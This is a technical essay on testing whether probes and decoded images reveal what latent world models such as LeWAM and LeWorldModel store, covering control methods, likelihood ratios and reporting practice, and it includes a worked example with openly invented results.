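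The probes test LeWAM's encoded latents, while the misplaced boxes appear in images decoded from predicted latents. This difference matters little here because the predictor receives only the encoded latents and the actions, and the people who chose the actions never saw the boxes, which the researchers added later. If the encoded latents contain nothing about where the boxes are, the predicted latents can't either. Information missing from the predicted latents could still be in the encoded ones, because a predictor can lose information.

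All of this concerns the position of the boxes, not their presence. Every scene has two boxes, so presence never varies and its $R^2$ is undefined for any probe. The decoder can store "two grey boxes" in its weights and draw them regardless of the latent.

That doesn't fully explain the pictures, though. A decoder that minimised squared error and had no information about the positions would draw each box as a smear over the area where it wobbles, which might look like a missing box. A distinct box that appears in different wrong places is harder to explain, because this decoder is deterministic and its input is the latent, so if the drawn box moves between frames, the latent must have changed.

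That change could reflect the arm rather than the box. With only 200 recordings, the decoder may have learned that certain arm positions tend to go with certain box positions, and so moved the drawn box whenever the arm moved. This seems the most likely explanation, and the mistake would still be the decoder's, which is the paper's view.

The simulator allows more direct tests. Researchers could move only the boxes, encode the frames before and after, and compare the change in the latent with the change caused by moving the cube the same distance. They could also remove the boxes from the scene, encode the new frames, and decode the latents. If two boxes still appeared, the decoder would be adding them.

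The same paper's Push-T experiment added a moving dot and a sliding bar. The linear probe's $R^2$ for these was also 0.00, with a correlation of 0.06. Both are almost completely missing from the decoded rollouts, so the picture agrees with the probe and there is no misplaced object to explain.

### Probing encoded or predicted latents

Maes and colleagues describe their probes as reading a given embedding, which suggests that they probed latents from the encoder rather than the predictor. The probes' high scores therefore don't show that the predictor preserves the block's location and angle in a rollout.

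A probe on encoded latents can't detect bad dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) with CartPole, a task where a moving cart must swing a pole upright. They planned with the true simulator in place of a learned model and added increasing noise to its predictions. Probes still read the state perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1, even as the noise ruined the planning.

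They also trained three kinds of world model and measured how well each one's predicted latents match the encoded latents of the true future frames. They call this match, measured as an $R^2$, latent rollout consistency. TD-MPC2, a world model that learns from rewards without reconstructing images, scored only 0.30 after ten steps on CartPole. Yet its encoded latents recorded the positions well and the velocities moderately well.

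To find out which quantities go wrong, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted probes on encoded latents, then applied the frozen probes to predicted latents. In their CartPole examples, the probe readings for all three image-trained models diverged from the true movement within 30 steps.

A frozen probe can't learn to correct the model's mistakes, but it can be inaccurate on predicted latents that differ from those it was fitted on. High rollout consistency makes its readings easier to trust, because the predicted latents are then close to the encoded ones. LeWorldModel's rollout consistency on CartPole was 0.97 after ten steps.

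### Controls for the probe

A flexible probe can compute a quantity from other information in the latent, so its success partly reflects its own training. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the probe to predict the labels. They then subtract the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real task, and call the difference selectivity.

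A researcher could adapt this to Push-T by dividing the table into 100 squares, giving each a random number, and training the probe to predict the number of the square under the block. Nothing in a world model's training would lead it to store these numbers, so if the probe predicts them well in new frames, the probe itself must have learned the arbitrary rule from the block's position. The same probe's success on a real quantity would then be little evidence of how the latent represents it.

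Shuffled targets are a different control. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a small network with the true state as its input and shuffled values as its targets, then tested it against the correct values. With no rule to learn, such a network tends to guess close to the average, so its error is mainly a measure of the base rate. They report each probe's error as a percentage of this control's error:

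$$\epsilon = 100 \times \frac{\text{probe's mean absolute error}}{\text{control's mean absolute error}}$$

Most errors were between 0% and 7% for positions and between 3% and 22% for velocities. An error of 100% would mean the probe did no better than the control.

The LeWAM paper also reports a shuffled-target control, whose $R^2$ was zero or negative for every model and task. This is the expected result whatever the latents contain. Unlike a control task, shuffling can't show whether a probe is flexible enough to construct the answer itself. It also doesn't reveal leakage between neighbouring frames, because shuffling gives them unrelated targets. Splitting the data by episode, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did, prevents this leakage.

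The best check is often a case with a known answer. A single image doesn't show how fast the CartPole cart is moving, so a latent computed from one image shouldn't reveal the cart's velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on one frame at a time, and the probes' velocity error was about 130% for both. The error fell to between 10% and 11% with three frames, and to between 1% and 2% when they also gave the encoder the true velocities. The probes therefore recovered velocity only when the encoder's input contained information about it.

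Untrained encoders are a useful comparison for probes as well as for decoders. In the cartoon scenes that Kutluozen and colleagues used, a linear probe for object positions reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 on a trained network and 0.66 on an untrained one. Because the untrained network scored so high, the trained network's score alone is weak evidence that training taught it about object positions.

### When the probe and the picture share an error

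The probe and the decoder usually learn from the same frames, so they can learn the same misleading correlation. In the four-detail example, where the latent stores only the block's side, both learn to put the shadow opposite the block, which is right in 98% of frames. The table compares the probe with an ideal stochastic decoder.

| | Frames with the usual shadow | Frames with the unusual shadow |
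|---|---|---|
| Probe matches the real shadow | 100% | 0% |
| Picture matches the real shadow | 98% | 2% |
| Probe and picture agree | 98% | 98% |

The probe and the picture agree just as closely when both are wrong. A network that measures shadows in the decoded picture could have the same fault if it learned to infer a faint shadow from the block's position.

A balanced test set, in which half the frames have an unusual shadow, would expose the problem. A linear probe fitted on ordinary frames predicts 0.98 or 0.02 for the shadow's side and has an $R^2$ of 0.92 on ordinary test frames. On the balanced set, its $R^2$ falls to −0.92. If the latent stored the shadow separately and the probe had learned to decode it, the $R^2$ would remain near 1.

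Ridge regression can blur this distinction. Suppose the latent stores both sides as two numbers $b$ and $s$ that are each −1 or +1, and the probe must predict $s$. A probe without a penalty gives all its weight to $s$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights become about 0.62 for $s$ and −0.33 for $b$, because splitting the weight between two correlated numbers reduces the penalty. The $R^2$ is above 0.99 in ordinary frames but only 0.49 in unusual ones. A partial drop therefore doesn't prove that the latent lacks a separate record of the shadow. Here the prediction always has the correct sign, so a probe that only had to choose between left and right would make no mistakes.

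Researchers can also test probes outside the range of their training data. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) did this with eight trained image networks and rendered scenes of two spheres. The camera moved around the spheres while their centres stayed at the same pixels, and linear probes predicted the viewing direction from each network's features. For comparison, another small network received only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows.

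For new camera paths within the range of the training positions, the measurements gave an average error of 2.4°, while the probes' errors were between 2° and 7°. A good probe score in this range could therefore have come from a few visible cues. Outside this range, the error from the measurements rose to 63°, compared with 90° for random guessing. Seven of the eight probes still had errors between 6° and 8°, and the eighth had 22°.

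The same test gave a different result when Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders. The probes for both networks examined in detail failed outside the training range. The visible top of a cylinder changes with the camera's height as well as its direction, and the cameras outside the range were also at unfamiliar heights. The probes had probably relied on a cue that was consistent only among the training cameras.

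For a world model, a researcher could fit the probe on frames with the block in one part of the table and test it on frames with the block in another. If the probe still predicted the block's position accurately, that would be good evidence that the latent represents position consistently across the table. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the latent may still contain the new positions but represent them differently.

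Probes can also be tested across visual styles. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes on features from cartoon scenes in one style, either underwater or Western, and tested them on scenes with the same layout in the other. The probes' correlation with object positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for an untrained one. The probes had relied partly on patterns specific to one style, but some of what the trained network had learned about position carried over.

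### Information that is readable but unused

A probe can read information that the decoder doesn't use. In the image generator PixArt-α, one of the networks Ding studied, linear probes found the viewing direction in the features at the scene's two spheres. Removing the components that the probes identified raised the direction error in the next layer from 7° to 37°, so later layers depended on them. But when Ding set these components to a direction 90° or 180° away while the generator redrew a scene, the view turned by at most 7°. The spheres' material, the shadows and the ground's texture changed instead. Ding concludes that the generator sets the viewpoint using evidence spread across the floor, shadows and background.

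To test whether a world model's decoder uses the information a probe reads, a researcher can change the latent just enough to shift the probe's estimate of a block's angle by 20°, then decode the edited latent. If the block in the image turns by about 20°, the decoder uses that information. If it doesn't turn, the decoder may be getting the angle from other parts of the latent, or the edited latent may be unlike any in the decoder's training data.

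The planner may not use the information either. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2026) compares probe scores with planning success for several versions of LeWorldModel trained on Push-T. One version was also trained to recover the action taken between two frames from their latents. Another, called DA-LeWM, was trained to do this and to predict the next action from the current latent and a goal. A further version added rough estimates of reward and value to both objectives.

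A test of how well latent distance guides the planner used 64 random action sequences for each of 30 pairs of starting points and goals. The sequences were ranked once by the distance between the predicted latent and the goal's latent, and once by the true distance to the goal in the simulator. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Version | State probe $R^2$ | Rank correlation | Planning success |
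|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With action recovery | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With both action tasks, reward and value | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.41 | 92.7% |

Linear probe scores for the state, the action and the goal-directed action differ by at most about 0.03 between these versions, while planning success varies by 43 percentage points. One likely reason is that a probe can recover details that barely affect the latent distances the planner compares.

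Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the probe, predicting the latent from the object positions, to measure how much of the latent those positions account for. In their trained network, the 12 positions explained only 18% of the latent's variance, although a linear probe could predict them from the latent with an $R^2$ of 0.88. A planner that measured distance in this latent would respond mostly to information other than the object positions.

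Distance explains only part of the difference in planning success. The version with action recovery has almost the same rank correlation as DA-LeWM but succeeds far less often. By the end of the planner's search, when only similar plans remain, the rank correlation is close to zero for every version. The state probes use encoded latents, whereas the planner ranks predicted ones, so part of DA-LeWM's advantage may come from better predictions, which these probes can't detect.

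Wang and colleagues trained each version once for this comparison, for a single pass through the data, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. After ten passes, DA-LeWM succeeded in 98.7% of trials, only 2.7 points above the published result for LeWorldModel. The 43-point difference therefore applies to briefly trained models. At that stage, the state was already easy to read from their latents, but the latents were not yet equally useful for planning.

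## How often the controls are wrong, alone and together

Probes, null decoders and repeated decoding can all give wrong answers about what a latent contains. Researchers can't count these errors on an ordinary world model because they don't know the right answers, so they need latents whose content they already know.

### Testing a control on latents with known content

A simulator makes such latents easy to build. To find out how often a control is wrong about the floor's colour, for example, a researcher can:

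1. Render every scene twice, once as it is and once with the floor always grey.
2. Encode the always-grey version and pair its latent with the ordinary frame. This latent can't contain anything about the real floor.
3. Build a second set of latents by mixing the true colour into the first set.
4. Train a decoder and a probe on each set, then run the control on new frames.
5. Count the *false passes*, where the control finds a colour that the latent lacks, and the *misses*, where it fails to find one that the latent contains.

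The false-pass rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and the numerator is 1 minus the miss rate.

The floor is convenient to withhold because nothing else in the scene predicts it. If the researcher withholds the shadow instead, the block still predicts it, so a positive result is an error only if the researcher claims that the latent stores the shadow separately.

The miss rate depends on how the researcher adds the colour to the latent. A decoder can easily use a colour that has its own number, but it may fail to use one that changes many numbers slightly. Repeating the test with stronger and weaker colour signals shows how faint a signal can be before the control misses it.

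A control's false-pass rate also depends on how common the detail is. One control counts a detail as being in the latent if eight decodings agree on it. When the latent lacks both the lamp and the floor, this rule wrongly passes the lamp in 66% of sets and the floor in fewer than 1%. An average of the two rates would be wrong for both details, so researchers have to measure the rate for details about as common as the one in question.

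No published study appears to report how often these controls are wrong, alone or together, for a world model's image decoder. The closest comparisons come from other kinds of visual explanation and from brain decoding.

### How saliency maps were checked

A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier, but it can look convincing just because it traces an object's outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time. If a map explains what the network learned, this should change the map. The paper also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on random labels.

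*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the network had learned from correct or random labels. Some numerical measures distinguished maps that looked alike, so whether a method passed depended partly on how researchers compared the maps.

The check's result also depended on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects and trained separate networks to name different objects, so the correct map was known. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the check, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

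*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the 2018 check, found that its maps changed greatly after randomisation, and took this as a sign that they show what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a meaningless pattern computed from the weights would also change. Similarly, if replacing the latent changes the decoded picture, the picture depends on the latent but may still misrepresent what the latent contains.

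Tests with known answers are more demanding. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded backgrounds and assumes that a classifier must rely on the shape. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) avoids this assumption by using synthetic images in which one region affects only the length of the network's output vector, which the next step discards. The region therefore can't change the prediction, so any importance a method assigns to it is an error. A floor that is always grey provides the same kind of test for a decoder.

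### Error rates from brain decoding

In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often reconstructed photographs contain objects that were in the originals, and how often they contain objects that weren't. For each of 12 groups of objects, such as animals, they took one person's training data and removed every photograph that contained an object from the group. They then ran object detectors on the reconstructions of new photographs.

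| Training data | Object drawn when it was in the photograph | Object drawn when it wasn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the group | 41.1% | 2.01% | about 20 |
| Excludes the group | 8.7% | 1.23% | about 7 |

Removing the group lowered the rate of false objects, but it lowered the rate of correct objects much more, so a drawn object became weaker evidence that the latent contained it. A low false-pass rate is therefore not enough to make a control good.

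An object's absence from the reconstruction was weak evidence whether or not the training data included the group. The likelihood ratio for a missing object was 0.589/0.980, or about 0.6, when the group was included. When it was excluded, the ratio was about 0.92, which barely changes the odds.

A ratio of 20 can also leave considerable doubt when the object is rare. On average, only 46% of the reconstructions that showed an object came from photographs that contained it, even when the training data included the group.

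Much of the failure would not have shown up in the usual scores. With the group excluded, the MindEye2 system drew the right object in only 9.6% of cases. Yet measured by CLIP features, its reconstruction was closer to the true photograph than to another one 83.5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues knew what each person had seen, but not what the brain scan had recorded, so a missing animal may reflect a poor scan rather than a poor decoder. These figures therefore aren't error rates for a test of what the scan contains. A simulator removes the uncertainty about what was recorded because the researcher can decide what goes into the latent.

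### What a small test can establish

Suppose a control produces no false passes in $n$ independent trials. The 95% upper limit on its false-pass rate $p$ is the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a control gives no false passes in 30 trials, the upper limit on its false-pass rate is about 10%. Even if the control never misses a detail that is present, these trials support a likelihood ratio of only about 10. The true ratio may be much higher, but demonstrating a ratio near 100 takes about 300 trials without a false pass.

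| Trials | Upper limit with no false passes | Ratio demonstrated | Upper limit with one false pass | Ratio demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 | 14.9% | 7 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | 1.6% | 64 |

Misses lower these ratios further. If the control finds the detail in 27 of 30 latents that contain it, its true success rate could be as low as 76%. Combined with 30 trials without a false detection on latents that lack the detail, this result demonstrates a ratio of about 8.

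Thirty frames from one episode don't amount to 30 trials, because they show nearly the same scene. Kamitani and Shirakawa estimate the effective number of trials when each pair has a correlation of $\varrho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\varrho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 between trials, 300 trials give about as much information as 10 independent ones, and adding more trials would not raise that above 10. The formula assumes normally distributed measurements, so it's only a rough guide for pass/fail counts.

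What counts as an independent trial also depends on the claim. Testing one decoder on 300 unrelated scenes measures that decoder's error rate. To learn how reliable the method is in general, a researcher would have to train several decoders, since another training run could produce different errors.

### Why the ratios don't multiply

The table below shows the results of each control on the four-detail example. The latent stores only the block's side. The percentages in the third column show how often each detail matches the real frame. A post-hoc decoder alone wouldn't distinguish the details, because an ideal stochastic decoder draws all four sharply.

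| Detail | Eight decodings of one latent | Normal decoder against null decoder | Block's side replaced in the latent | Probe | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Always agree | 100% against 50% | Block moves | Always right | Stored: the latent alone determines it |
| Shadow | Agree in 85% of sets | 96% against 50% | Shadow moves | Right except in unusual frames | Implied: it follows the block even when the real shadow doesn't |
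| Lamp | All lit in 66% of sets | 90.5% against 90.5% | No effect | Always predicts "lit" | Invented: the decoder draws the usual lamp |
| Floor | Agree in under 1% of sets | 50% against 50% | No effect | No better than guessing | Invented: the decoder's noise sets the colour |

The decoder and the probe both learned from the same frames that shadows fall opposite the block. This one rule explains all four results that someone could cite as evidence that the latent stores the shadow separately.

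The correct way to combine two positive results, $C_1$ and $C_2$, is:

$$\frac{\Pr(C_1, C_2 \mid T)}{\Pr(C_1, C_2 \mid \neg T)} = \frac{\Pr(C_1 \mid T)}{\Pr(C_1 \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{\Pr(C_2 \mid C_1, T)}{\Pr(C_2 \mid C_1, \neg T)}$$

The last denominator is the number of cases where one control gives a false pass. The other control's false-pass rate in those cases can be close to 1 if both rely on the same misleading correlation, even when each control seldom errs.

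Suppose three controls each detect a detail 90% of the time when the latent contains it and 5% of the time when it doesn't. A positive result from one control has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. If the controls err independently, three positive results have a combined ratio of 18³, or 5,832. But if a correlation in the training frames makes all three pass in 4% of the cases where the latent lacks the detail, the combined ratio can't exceed 0.90/0.04, or 22.5, so three positive results are at most slightly stronger evidence than one.

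Researchers can measure the combined ratio directly by running all the controls on the same latents, whose contents are known, and counting how often they all pass. They can also make the controls less alike, for instance by fitting a probe on frames with equal numbers of usual and unusual shadows so that it doesn't learn the rule that misleads the decoder.

### Showing the best result

Choosing which results to show can weaken the evidence as much as a poor control does. In an example with assumed figures, Kamitani and Shirakawa start with a test that a spurious result passes 2% of the time and a genuine one 90% of the time, a ratio of 45. A researcher then tries 20 independent versions of the analysis and reports the best. The probability that at least one spurious result passes is:

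$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The ratio falls to 0.90/0.33, or about 2.7, if the success rate for genuine results stays at 90%. Choosing the best of 20 would raise that rate too, but to at most 100%, so the ratio could not exceed about 3. After 35 attempts, a false pass is more likely than not.

A stochastic decoder that receives no information about the floor draws the right floor colour half of the time. If a researcher decodes the latent five times and keeps the image most like the real frame, that image can have the right floor colour in 97% of cases. The chosen image does carry information about the floor, but that information came from the comparison with the real frame.

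The same thing happens when someone picks the most convincing episode for a figure, or the decoder checkpoint that makes the rollouts look best. Choosing examples at random avoids it. Shirakawa and colleagues note that the StableDiffusionReconstruction team showed the best of five images in its original study, but later generated five for each photograph and showed three chosen at random. A researcher who does want to show the best result should give the null decoder the same number of attempts and the same selection rule.

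### A doubtful box, from picture to claim

The misplaced boxes in LeWAM's decoded rollouts can serve as a complete example. The model, decoder and recordings come from *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*. The replay test is a proposal, and its results are invented.

Suppose a decoded frame from the Lift task shows a grey box to the left of the cube. The box is present in all these recordings, so the claim to test is that the latent specifies its position.

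Because the decoder is deterministic and was trained on a frozen model, neither random noise nor the image loss can explain the position. Either the latent specifies the position or the decoder supplies it, perhaps by associating it with the arm's position.

The paper kept 20 of its 200 recordings for evaluation, and the model hasn't seen these. Twenty clean trials would demonstrate a ratio of only about 7. But the boxes don't affect the robot, so researchers can replay each recording 15 times with new random box movements. This gives 300 trials and breaks any link between the arm and the boxes.

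Each trial encodes one frame, decodes the latent and measures where the box appears. It then compares the measured position with the box's true position and nine others drawn at random from the same range. The trial passes if the true position is the nearest of the ten. When no box is visible, the program picks one of the ten at random. If the latent contains nothing about the position, 10% of trials will pass. The test needs only encoded latents, because the predictor has no other source of information about the boxes.

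Two sets of known latents show whether the test works. For one, the researchers encode copies of the frames in which the boxes stay still, then score the pictures against the moving boxes. For the other, they scramble the true box positions with a fixed random network, add the result to LeWAM's latents and train a new decoder of the same design. Suppose the results are:

| Latents | Passes in 300 trials |
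|---|---|
| Box movement withheld | 29 (10%) |
| Box positions added | 276 (92%) |
| LeWAM's own | 33 (11%) |

LeWAM's pass rate is close to chance, with a 95% upper limit of about 14%. If its latent specified the position in a share $f$ of frames as clearly as the added numbers do, the expected pass rate would be $0.10 + 0.82f$. By this estimate, the 14% limit means $f$ is at most about 5%.

LeWAM may still store the position in a form that this decoder can't use. A small nonlinear probe, fitted on other replays with random box movements, would test for that. If the probe recovers the added positions but no position from LeWAM's own latents, the case that those latents lack the position becomes stronger. It strengthens by less than the product of the two ratios, because the probe and the decoder may both fail on the same encoding.

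"LeWAM's latent contains nothing about the boxes" would still be too strong a conclusion. The results support something closer to this:

In 300 replays of 20 held-out Lift recordings, the boxes decoded from LeWAM's latents were in the correct positions about as often as expected by chance (11% against 10%). When box positions were added to the latents, a decoder of the same design placed the boxes correctly in 92% of trials. The box positions in LeWAM's decoded rollouts therefore probably come from the decoder and should not count as predictions.

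This wording leaves open whether the latent records that boxes are present, and whether another training run of LeWAM would give the same result. If LeWAM had passed 250 trials instead, the researchers could have claimed that its encoded latents usually specify the position. They would still have needed to test predicted latents separately before trusting the box in a rollout.

### What to disclose

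Readers can judge a decoded picture only if they know how the researchers produced and chose it. A report should give:

- the frames and kinds of latent the decoder trained on, everything it receives as input, and whether its loss could change the world model
- its error on unseen episodes, beside the error of always drawing the average image
- the number of samples per latent, with the guidance strength and number of denoising steps for a diffusion decoder
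- how the researchers chose the frames, and how many episodes, decoders and settings they tried
- the results of every control, including those that found nothing, and exactly what information each null control lacked
- the number of independent trials behind each error rate

*LeWAM* (2026), a paper on a different model with the same name, gives some of this information. It trained its decoders on 150,000 frames from frozen world models and excluded the episodes shown in the figures, so the decoders can't have memorised those episodes. The paper also presents the pictures as showing the physical information available to each model's dynamics. Excluding the episodes can't establish this, because a decoder can draw a clear robot arm partly from its prior.

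Complete reporting is rare even in brain decoding, where researchers have debated these problems for longer. Zhang and colleagues applied a ten-item checklist to ten studies of imagined pictures. None of the studies reported every item in a form readers could check. Only one fully reported a control without the relevant brain signal, and none reported how well its generator recovered an image from the correct features.

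Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that researchers who admit to trying many analyses may fare worse in peer review than those who don't. They want journals not to count such openness against a paper. They also recommend publishing a record of the analyses run rather than just a total, because the total would depend on what counts as a separate attempt.
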